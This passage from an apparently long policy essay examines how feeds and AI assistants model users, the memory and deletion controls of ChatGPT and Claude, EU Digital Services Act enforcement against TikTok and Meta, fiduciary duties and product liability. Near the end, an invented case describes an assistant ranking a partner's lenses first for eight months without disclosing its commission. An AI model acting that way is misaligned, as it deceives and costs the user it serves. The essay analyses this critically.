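- why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose at hand
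- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The inference about Helen's time comes from a relative's illness, so it plausibly invades her privacy. The operator might have good statistics on how many carers prefer part-time work and still fail on relevance, because Helen asked for accounting jobs, not for jobs that suit carers. The proposal's main attraction is that it covers inferences that are true but should not affect the decision, which a right to correct errors does not.

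The proposal has limits too. An operator would presumably justify whole kinds of inference in advance, which wouldn't tell Helen why her list had no senior posts. The proposal also assumes that someone can put the inference into words. An inference like "short of time" is easy to justify or attack, but it isn't clear what an operator would have to justify about the 57th number in a learned vector.

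China has gone further in giving users control. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, require operators to let users select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics used for recommendations, and to offer a way to turn personalised recommendations off. A user doesn't have to show that a tag is wrong or that it led to any decision, so this right is much easier to use than the European ones. But tags belong to the explicit profile. If a platform also ranks videos with a learned vector, a user who deletes the tag "fitness" may keep seeing fitness videos because her viewing history still shapes the vector.

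### How assistants store what they remember

AI assistants have made this view more practical, since much of their memory consists of ordinary sentences. They use three main methods, often together:

- **Saved notes** are short statements that the system stores separately from the chats. ChatGPT's first memory system, launched in April 2024, relied on these.
- **Summaries** combine many past chats into one account, as ChatGPT's newer memory does. OpenAI introduced the first version in April 2025 and a more capable one in June 2026. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one once the date has gone by.
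- **Retrieval** happens at the time of answering. The system searches past chats for passages that bear on the question and adds them to the text that the model processes before it replies.

Retrieval makes inferences hard to inspect. The system can find Helen's remark about dialysis and draw a conclusion from it while writing an answer. If it doesn't store that conclusion, she will find no record of it in her saved notes.

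The controls differ between products. The table compares those in ChatGPT, as described in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, with those in the assistant Claude, as described in Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What users can read | A summary that may omit details, and a list of sources under some replies | A list of all stored topics, and links to the past chats a reply refers to |
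| What users can correct | The summary and saved notes | Each topic, in the settings or by asking in a chat |
| What remains after users delete a chat | Any separate saved note made from it | Memory entries made from it |
| Sensitive subjects such as health | Can appear in memory if the user shares them | Not stored unless the user opts in |

Gemini also lets users add facts in its settings or by asking in a chat, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

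Claude's list is the more complete of the two, and its entries are short enough to check. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who corrects a company's old name once, and the correction applies to all later conversations. But the list covers only stored topics. On paid plans Claude can also search old chats, so it may still use a remark after the user has deleted the topic, unless she also turns off the search or deletes the chat.

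ChatGPT's list of sources comes closest to showing effects, because it can link a reply to a specific chat, file or email. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. The list also doesn't show how the reply would have differed without a source. This matters for someone in Helen's position because ChatGPT can use remembered details to word its web searches, and a search for part-time jobs will not return senior full-time ones.

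### What deletion leaves behind

If Helen deletes the chat in which she mentioned dialysis, a note based on it can remain. To remove a fact completely from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved note and the original chat, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days.

Anthropic's older memory system, which some workplace customers still have, handled deletion better. It wrote a daily summary of a user's chats, and deleting a chat also removed its contents from the summary. The new system lets users see more, in more readable entries, but those entries no longer disappear with the chats they came from, so users have to do more of the cleaning up themselves.

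A summary is a new piece of text, so the system can delete it along with its source only if it has recorded which source it came from. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes the same problem within a single chat. In its example, a user deletes two messages that reveal a location, but two later messages still contain enough to work it out. Similarly, Helen's assistant might have written "since Thursdays are difficult for you" in a reply about something else.

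*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with persistent memory, found that the controls companies describe publicly usually only let users edit memory or turn it off. They rarely show where a derived memory came from or what permission applied when the system wrote it, and they rarely let users undo an outside action that the memory influenced. If an assistant has already declined an interview on Helen's behalf because of a mistaken memory, correcting the memory won't restore the interview.

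Slavkovik and colleagues warned that an operator can rebuild a deleted model of a person from the traces it came from. An assistant can also keep a conclusion about someone after the traces behind it are gone. A right to delete would therefore have to cover both the traces and the conclusions drawn from them.

### Designs for a more legible memory

Some researchers store each memory as a separate object with its source and conditions of use attached. Verì (2026), in *Relic and Gumi*, describes a companion chatbot that may bring up a memory only if the user has confirmed it, it hasn't expired and the user allows follow-up. The memory service is working software, but Verì has not verified that deleting a memory removes every copy, and a screen where users could contest memories is still future work.

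The design also deliberately hides some inferences from users. If the system flags a sensitive pattern in what someone writes, the flag goes to the researchers, and the chatbot receives only an instruction, such as to slow down. This may be kind, and it keeps the chatbot from acting as a doctor, but the inference still affects the user, who doesn't see it.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) sets out a research design in which every fact has a category and a rule for how long it lasts. A diagnosis of ADHD would count as core identity and persist, while a meeting at 3pm would fade. Users could see why a fact was still there, move it to another category or change how long the system keeps it.

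*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a working system that gives the user a larger part in writing the model of her. Tempo takes screenshots of her computer use, and a language model groups them into actions, then activities, then long-term goals. She can rewrite any of these, and the system treats her edits as constraints on later inferences. For example, Tempo might conclude from spreadsheets and school searches that she wants to move to a cheaper city, and she could change this to building a stable home for a growing family.

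Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data can't always settle which account of a person's goals is right, because the same behaviour can fit several goals. If so, the user's edits both fix mistakes and add information that the screenshots don't contain. Fourteen people used Tempo for a week. It builds an account of their goals but leaves other software to act on it, so the effects of those actions remain unexplained.

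The most ambitious design, Latent Mirror, is only a proposal. Huang and colleagues imagine a user who wonders why her assistant keeps steering her towards low-sodium recipes and short walks. Latent Mirror would search her past conversations and the model's internal activations, and suggest that the assistant has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom she mentioned once. She could then suppress that inference and compare the new answers with the old ones. The design would extend TalkTuner, an existing interface that lets users view and adjust a chatbot's internal estimates of their demographic traits.

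Latent Mirror would cover all four levels, including the implicit profile that tags and notes miss. But the methods it needs are unreliable. Software that translates activations into sentences can produce descriptions that the model's computation doesn't support, and suppressing one feature can change unrelated behaviour. Huang and colleagues also note that a hiring model may detect a trait without the trait affecting its recommendation. Helen's case is the reverse, because both inferences affected the result but suppressing either one alone would not change it.

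### The objection that people will game the system

People who know how a system classifies them can change their behaviour to get a better result. Delacroix and Veale (2019), in *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self*, mention in passing that users who understand a system better may want to work against it, work with it differently or customise it.

How much this objection matters depends on what the person can change. If a lender reveals that missed payments lower a score, applicants may start paying on time, which is what the lender wants. But if it reveals that shopping at discount stores lowers the score, applicants can shop elsewhere without becoming more likely to repay, and the signal loses its value. The objection is therefore strongest where operators rely on indirect signals that are easy to fake. Some of these, such as the choice of shop, are probably also among the least likely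 to pass Wachter and Mittelstadt's test of relevance.

Fraud detection is an exception. It often has to rely on signals that are easy to fake, and a driver under suspicion shouldn't be able to delete the tag "suspected fraud", though she could still have a right to see and contest it. For a feed or a personal assistant, gaming is hardly a problem, because a user who edits her profile to get different recommendations is mostly stating what she wants.

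### The objection that a readable profile exposes people

If people can read the profile a system keeps of them, so can anyone else who opens it. Popular Science warns that someone could get into a ChatGPT account and go through its memories, or that OpenAI's databases could leak. The intruder could read the old chats too, but could read a summary in a minute instead of spending days on a year of chats.

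The profile may also contain things the person has never put into words. When Tempo's first author ran the system on his own computer use, it combined classical music videos, food orders, health-monitoring research and election news into an activity it described as managing homesickness and cultural identity. Latent Mirror would turn a pattern of recipes into a written suspicion of illness. In both cases, making the model legible creates a new sensitive document.

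Delacroix and Veale argue that people need to keep a gap between the self they show and the self they conceal, and that accurate profiling closes it. Giving someone a copy of her profile doesn't reopen the gap. They doubt that correcting the imbalance of knowledge is enough, and would rather have systems that people can adapt to purposes the designers didn't plan.

The worry about exposure seems a good reason to limit what systems infer and store, but a weaker reason to keep people from seeing what is already there, because the operator can use an inference whether or not its subject can read it. Claude reduces the risk by not storing sensitive topics by default, and an operator could also require a password to display a profile. That would stop a flatmate from reading it, but not necessarily an employer. Anthropic says that on Claude's workplace plans, the account's owners can't view a member's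 individual memories, but administrators can export them along with the conversation history.

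## The view that public bodies should oversee the whole system

Some people want a regulator to oversee the settings that apply to everyone, such as the share weight in Ruth's feed, because correcting the model of one person doesn't change those settings. They argue that many harms show up only when someone compares large numbers of users, and that relying on individual rights leaves the most work to people with the least time and knowledge to do it.

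### Harms that no single case reveals

Suppose a change to a feed raises the share of teenagers who regularly sleep too little from 10% to 11%. Among a million teenagers, the number rises from 100,000 to 110,000. None of the 110,000 can tell whether she would have slept better without the change, even with an accurate explanation of why she saw a particular video at midnight. But someone who compares teenagers who got the change with teenagers who didn't can see the extra 10,000.

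In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) warned that the search for a right to an explanation could distract people from better remedies, or even encourage a "transparency fallacy", which they later described as an illusion of remedy (*Enslaving the Algorithm*, 2018). For example, someone who is refused a loan might get a clear account of the lender's reasoning and still be unable to change the decision or the scoring rule.

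The Dun & Bradstreet ruling has since strengthened the right to an explanation, but the right still concerns one person's result. Edwards and Veale saw more promise in privacy by design, impact assessments and certification, which can influence a system before anyone complains. They also saw promise in two individual rights, the right to erase data and the right to move it to another company.

Solove (2023) goes further in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, arguing that privacy rights fail even at their main aim of giving people control over their data. They also weren't designed to control how companies collect and use data. Using these rights takes time, few people know enough to use them well, and, as Solove adds on his blog, they don't scale to the number of companies involved. If 100 companies hold data about someone and each request takes half an hour, including reading the reply,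 she needs 50 hours to ask all of them once. People's choices also affect one another, as when a platform predicts one person's behaviour from other people's.

This seems a strong argument against relying on individual rights alone, but a weaker one against having them. Regulators can also learn where to look from individual complaints, such as the drivers' complaints that led to the Dutch case against Uber.

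### How the Digital Services Act works

The EU's Digital Services Act is the fullest working example of public oversight. Legislators adopted it in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest duties cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission supervises. Five sets of duties matter most for a feed:

1. **Disclosure (Article 27).** A platform must explain in plain language, in its terms and conditions, the main parameters of its recommender system. This includes the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change them.
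2. **A feed without profiling (Article 38).** The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling.
3. **Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35).** At least once a year, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including those that come from the design of their recommender systems. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.
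4. **Independent audit (Article 37).** Once a year, an outside firm checks whether the platform has met its duties. If its opinion isn't positive, it must recommend specific measures, and the platform must publish the audit report.
5. **Access to data (Article 40).** Regulators can demand data to check compliance. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can obtain internal data to study systemic risks, and other qualifying researchers can get data that is already public on the platform.

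Articles 27 and 38 give individual users some rights, and a Dutch court has already ruled on how Meta must offer the choice of feeds. The Act also lets users appeal when a platform removes their posts, but not against the order of a feed. Article 27 would probably not have helped Ruth, because a statement that the feed favours posts she is likely to share would be true whether the share weight was 1 or 5.

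The risk assessment is better suited to her problem, because the company has to consider what its recommender system does to users in general. How well this works depends on what the company chooses to measure and whether anyone outside it can check.

### Compulsive use by minors in the risk reports

The Act neither defines nor expressly bans "addictive design", as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes. The Commission relies instead on Articles 34 and 35, which cover risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. The Act's preamble also mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions.

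The first two duties do little about this risk. A 14-year-old might read in the terms that TikTok takes viewing time into account, and she could switch to a feed without profiling. But that feed could still scroll endlessly and play each video automatically.

Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, reports that none of the ten systemic risks in TikTok's 2023 risk report explicitly covered excessive use. The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Later that year, TikTok added a risk category for online well-being and described measures such as a default 60-minute daily screen-time limit for minors. Isola thinks the timing was probably not a coincidence. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram still have no separate category for well-being, because Meta treats it as part of every other risk. Isola found no analysis in them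 of how features that prolong use might harm mental health.

In 2025 TikTok rated its "online engagement risks" as medium-high in severity and likely to occur, and rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, objects that one set of ratings covers the whole category, which ranges from long sessions to dangerous challenges. TikTok also rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as medium. ECNL (2026), a centre for non-profit law, complains that the company gave no substantive information about how it reached that rating.

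The figures TikTok published are hard to interpret. It reported removing 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm after users flagged them. Its main safeguard against repetition is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos that are each acceptable on their own. As Isola points out, TikTok doesn't remove those videos, so removal figures can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered hashtags or keywords, but not how much this changed what they saw.

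TikTok may have better evidence. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Bloomberg reported that an internal review found TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing that group with other users could show how well the changes worked.

Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared the European reports with documents from American lawsuits over harm to minors. The documents include the kind of data about TikTok that the reports lack:

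- About 13% of its American users under 18 spent more than 3.5 hours a day on the app.
- In internal studies, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 or 17 were active between midnight and 5am.
- Between 77% and 91% of users had daily screen-time reminders, which TikTok had turned on by default. Only about 1.5% used screen-time breaks.
- In one study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that urged them to take a break.

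The documents also suggest that TikTok limited how much its tools could achieve. An executive wrote that the company could accept a 5% drop in time spent by groups such as minors and excessive users, and product managers tracked the tools against that limit. The 10% of 13- to 17-year-old users who used TikTok most spent more than 242 minutes a day on it. A 5% drop would reduce 242 minutes to about 230. In TikTok's tests, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

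Many of these figures come from the plaintiffs' expert witnesses. Most are undated, some are older than TikTok's current tools, and they largely concern American users. The defendants say they haven't had a full chance to present their own evidence. Still, the documents show that TikTok could measure night-time use and the effects of its tools, so technical limits can't explain why its European reports contain so little about either.

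The problem extends beyond minors. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in how the largest platforms handle risks to public debate and elections between the first and second sets of reports. The regulators' board publishes an overview of the reports, and *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) urges the board to examine the companies' assessments more critically and to draw on research by academics and civil society.

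### Auditors paid by the platform

An audit should catch a weak risk report. Critics had long regarded platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and Zornetta (2026) considers the audits one of the Act's most significant attempts to make such disclosures reliable. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on algorithmic accountability, has criticised the Act for reserving the term "independent audits" for these commercial arrangements.

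In the first round of DSA audits, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). KPMG (2025), which sells these audits, found the published reports generally consistent in structure. But Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, found that auditors had no clear common standards for judging recommender systems, so the result depended on the firm and on how it defined the key terms. The Commission had already issued detailed rules on audits, but evidently they hadn't settled what a good feed audit should test.

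The case of X shows the problem with auditors' incentives. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on X's compliance with some of its duties, including the management of systemic risks. X then changed auditors, while the other platforms kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). This doesn't prove that X dropped FTI because of the criticism, but an auditor who wants to keep a client will surely notice the change.

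Researchers could provide a more independent check. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to apply for internal data, and in principle they could ask for the results of TikTok's screen-time tests. Researchers already had a right to public data, but that month the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made that right too hard to use.

### What the Commission has found

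In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings on design features that may encourage compulsive use or repeated exposure to harmful content.

| Date | Service and feature | Problem with the safeguards | Change the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok: infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Screen-time tools are easy to dismiss, and parental controls take time and skill | Disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system |
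| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook: the same features | Users can easily dismiss even the tools that are on by default for teenagers | Turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, introduce effective breaks, and make recommendations less engagement-oriented |
| 6 November | TikTok's For You feed: repeated videos on subjects such as sadness and body image | Dispersion is ineffective, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while | Base recommendations on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time |

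In its February notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission also criticises TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often users open it. An EU official told RTÉ that investigators had found serious shortcomings in several of TikTok's risk reports. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

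A right over single decisions would almost certainly miss the harm in the November case. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when this means endless videos about isolation. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Martin reports that they chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so they were looking for harm from the repetition. An official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. If that is right, a regulator can judge what a feed does to people without being able to explain each recommendation.

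Apparently, none of these findings had led to a final decision by mid-November 2026, when Dittmer's *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) still described the latest ones as preliminary. The Commission has told TikTok and Meta what it thinks they need to change, but hasn't yet ordered them to do it. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

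A platform could plausibly accept that its tools are too weak and still argue that it has the right to choose better ones itself. Article 35 requires effective safeguards but doesn't expressly require a platform to turn off infinite scroll, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable. Isola also points to a conflict with the business model, since longer sessions bring in more advertising and data. EU law protects the freedom to conduct a business, but not absolutely. In 2025 the Commission rejected X's argument that this freedom protected the design of its verification badges.

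A specific rule would avoid some of this dispute. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. But it is only a proposal, and the existing procedure is slow. By February 2027, three years will have passed since the Commission opened its TikTok case, so a child who was 14 then will be 17.

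### What a harmed person gets

The main objection is that none of this gives a remedy to someone already harmed. A risk report doesn't give a hearing to a teenager who has lost months of sleep to a feed, and a fine doesn't compensate her, because the money goes to the EU's budget. In Bovens's terms, the company answers to the Commission, and she has no part in that exchange. Anyone who thinks dignity requires a hearing will find this unsatisfactory even if the Commission does its job perfectly.

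Defenders of public oversight reply that an order can change the system for everyone, including people who would never complain. TikTok's own figures support the claim about reach, since the share of users who received a default reminder was at least fifty times the share who chose screen-time breaks. But the modest results of TikTok's tests suggest that a regulator has to check whether a default helps users, as well as whether it is in place.

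People can also act together. The Digital Services Act lets users, or an organisation acting for them, complain to a national regulator, and a separate EU directive lets consumer organisations go to court on behalf of many people. In *Commission’s preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA is a good step* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the February findings as confirmation of its long-standing concerns. An organisation like BEUC can pay for lawyers and experts whom a 14-year-old and her parents can't afford.

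The objection is also slightly too strong, because Article 54 of the Act lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a platform's breach. A final decision against TikTok could make the breach easier to prove. The teenager would still have to show that the breach caused her own loss of sleep, which none of the 110,000 in the example could do.

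## The view that operators should owe duties and pay for harm

A teenager who has to prove that a feed made her lose sleep knows far less about the feed than the company that chose its settings, ran the tests and earned the advertising money. Some people conclude that operators should be responsible when they control a system, profit from it, and betray or harm the people who use it. Nobody would then need to find the moment at which a feed or an assistant "decided" something about a person.

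Part of the argument is economic. Suppose a change to a feed earns the operator €2 million and does €5 million worth of harm, spread evenly over a million users. Each user loses €5, so nobody complains and the operator keeps the change. If the operator had to pay for the harm, it would lose €3 million overall and drop the change, even if no user understood what had happened. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued more generally in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a feed, that is usually the operator, because users can't see the settings. One difficulty is that somebody would have to bring a million claims for €5 each.

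Supporters of this view want operators to owe a duty of loyalty, to be liable for injuries, or both. An operator can breach a duty of loyalty without injuring anyone, while liability can make it pay for injuries even if it meant well.

### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must legally act in another person's interest. Jack Balkin, an American constitutional scholar, applied the idea to digital companies in a blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). He wanted to protect privacy without violating the First Amendment, since a company might claim that using or selling what it knows about people is free speech. A lawyer who sells a client's secrets can't make that claim, because the client had to trust the lawyer with them. Balkin thinks companies that collect data from people who depend on them are in a similar position. In *The Fiduciary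 Model of Privacy* (2020), he adds that these companies use the data to predict and control what people do.

Balkin's information fiduciaries would owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty, though these duties would be lighter than a doctor's. They could still earn money from data and show targeted advertising, but they could not win people's trust and then use the data against them. In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain give the example of a map app that recommends a route past a pancake restaurant as the best one only because the restaurant paid.

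An AI assistant that passed off paid placements as advice would break the same rule, as would a feed that reminded only supporters of the operator's favourite party to vote. But the engineers who raised the share weight in Ruth's feed would probably not have breached Balkin's duty, because they did not deceive her or use her data against her in any obvious way.

### A broader duty of loyalty

The American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog would go further. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), they argue that privacy law fails to stop companies from serving themselves at the expense of people who trust them. They propose what Harvard's Berkman Klein Center calls a "no conflict" rule, which would cover the design of people's online experiences as well as the handling of their data.

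Under such a rule, an operator would be in breach if it knew autoplay was keeping teenagers awake but left it on because longer sessions sell more advertising. The TikTok executive's message about accepting a 5% drop in time spent by groups such as minors would be useful evidence, because it shows the executive weighing the company's interest against theirs. The rule would also bar an assistant from ranking products by the commission they earn its operator.

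It is less clear whether the operator could fix this by telling users about the commission. Traditional fiduciary law lets a client agree to a conflict of interest after full disclosure. Hartzog and Richards distrust such agreements. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2022) presents loyalty as an answer to companies that use personal data to manufacture consent. They would presumably not accept a standing permission that a user gave in her first minute with an assistant.

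Critics have called these duties unnecessary, unworkable, too individualistic and too vague. The objection that they are vague has some merit. Ruth might enjoy quarrels, and the new weight left Colin's feed in its old order, so it isn't obvious what loyalty to both of them required. Hartzog and Richards reply partly by supplementing the general duty with specific rules on collection, personalisation, gatekeeping, influencing and mediation. This would help, but legislators would then have to write the rules for feeds and assistants that the general duty seemed to make unnecessary.

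Richard Whitt, a former Google policy lawyer, would rather create a new kind of company than reform existing ones. People could choose an intermediary to represent them in their dealings with platforms, much as they choose a lawyer. The intermediary would accept a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. In its weaker form, loyalty means avoiding conflicts of interest; in its stronger form, it means actively promoting the client's interests. The intermediary could reorder a feed to suit its client, or supply an assistant funded by subscriptions and taking no commissions. Whitt's proposal avoids having to turn an advertising company into a loyal adviser. But it helps only people who choose an intermediary, and reordering a feed would work only if the platform gave the intermediary access.

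### Users against shareholders

In the best-known objection to Balkin, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a company such as Facebook can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns most of his income by helping other businesses sell things to his patients. Few people would call that doctor a fiduciary just because a statute did. They also fear that Balkin's idea would make the public complacent about the platforms' power and willing to give up on stronger regulation. Tamara Piety, another law professor, agrees in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries* that Balkin's side is "a bit fuzzy" about how to reconcile the two sets of duties.

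Andrew Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that directors' duties to shareholders don't allow a company to break the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to pursue profit within that limit, as they do with environmental law. Solove thinks Khan and Pozen took the idea too literally, since he had wanted to borrow concepts from fiduciary law, not apply it directly. In *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, Harold Feld similarly values the fiduciary idea as a framework for privacy legislation.

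Tuch seems to be right about company law. Asset managers owe loyalty to their clients even though they have shareholders too. But an asset manager's clients pay for its services, whereas a feed's operator makes its money by selling its users' attention. A strict no-conflict rule would forbid much of that business, and a lenient one would change little. Legislators who want the strict rule could regulate the business model directly, which is close to what Khan and Pozen wanted. This objection is weaker against an assistant that people pay for, because its operator can make money without taking commissions.

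### What a claimant has to prove

Liability concerns whether the operator should pay for an injury, regardless of its loyalties. Lawyers distinguish several grounds for liability, which differ mainly in what the injured person has to prove.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | What she need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The operator owed her a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable company would, and this caused her harm | That the product as a whole was unsafe |
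| Defective design | The design was unsafe and caused her harm; in many American states, also that a safer design was feasible | Under strict product liability, that the designers were careless |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities, such as blasting | The activity caused her harm | Carelessness or a defect |

American judges sometimes describe negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a compulsory night-time break would cost a feed's operator €1 per teenager each year and would remove a 1% chance of harm worth €500. The break would prevent an average of €5 in harm, so omitting it would be careless. A claimant would need evidence for each number, and the operator holds most of it. A young woman nevertheless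 sued for negligence in *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, a Californian case about the design of the companies' apps.

Under strict liability, a person who sues does not have to show that the company acted unreasonably. In a product liability case, though, she still has to show that the product was defective. That can be difficult with a feed, which may work exactly as its designers intended.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

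The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes such claims easier. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product whether people install it or use it online, even if they pay nothing for it. Companies can't exclude their liability by contract, including through an assistant's terms of service.

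The Directive defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including careless use by children, and a product's ability to keep learning after release. A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by later updates within its control, which matters for a feed whose settings change constantly.

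Information is not a product, however, so an operator will probably argue that a user's distress came from the content of the videos. The user would have a stronger claim if she blamed the software that chose the videos and played them one after another. The Commission's November findings on TikTok fit this approach, since they concern the repetition of videos that were individually legal.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A teenager with diagnosed depression that could require therapy might qualify for compensation, but one who is only tired would not. The Directive doesn't cover financial loss alone, invasion of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may.

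The rules on evidence may help claimants most:

- **Disclosure.** Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in an understandable form. The court must protect trade secrets but can't treat them as an automatic reason to refuse.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
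- **Presumed causation.** If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to her harm, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. An operator whose own tests had revealed the problem would struggle to use this defence.

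These rules would have been useful in the European cases on compulsive use, where the most informative figures about TikTok came from American lawsuits. But they may not apply to today's feeds for some time. Products that reached the EU market before 9 December stay under the old rules until someone modifies them substantially. Continuous learning can count as such a modification, but generally only if the resulting change increases the danger and the original risk assessment didn't foresee it. Raising a share weight from 1 to 5 might well not qualify.

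National laws are also late. Only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished writing the Directive into national law by the end of August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps, while Reed Smith knew of no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which the government published on 27 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria had a ministry draft but still no government bill on 4 December.

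A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country puts it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant would probably have to rely on the older national rules, which judges should read in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows. The new laws may also differ between countries. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use a less demanding phrase than "excessive difficulties", although the Directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary this threshold.

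### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. National law would still have decided which losses people could claim for, so the proposal could have helped with claims for some of the financial loss and discrimination that the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

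The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The Greens also want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act doesn't give a harmed person a right to compensation, so her reply is a stronger argument about the burden on companies than about what their users can recover.

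### An assistant with a partner

Joel, an invented user, lives in an EU country that has put the Product Liability Directive into national law. He uses a new AI assistant that can suggest purchases under a standing permission. A contact lens seller that partners with the assistant's operator pays it a commission of €6 a month for each customer. For eight months the assistant puts the seller's lenses at the top of Joel's shortlist without mentioning the commission. Joel approves every order and pays €15 a month more than equally good lenses would cost. Over the eight months he loses €120 and the operator earns €48.

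| Version | What Joel would have to show | What he could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Balkin's fiduciary duty | The operator passed off a paid placement as advice | Probably his €120 or the operator's €48, if the law provides these remedies |
| Richards and Hartzog's duty of loyalty | The operator put its commission ahead of his interests | The same, perhaps even if the operator had disclosed the commission |
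| Whitt's intermediary | The intermediary he had chosen failed to protect him | Compensation from the intermediary, but nothing new from the operator |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused a kind of loss the law recognises | In many countries, nothing for a purely financial loss |
| Defective design, under the Directive | A defect that caused an injury or other covered damage | Nothing for the €120 |

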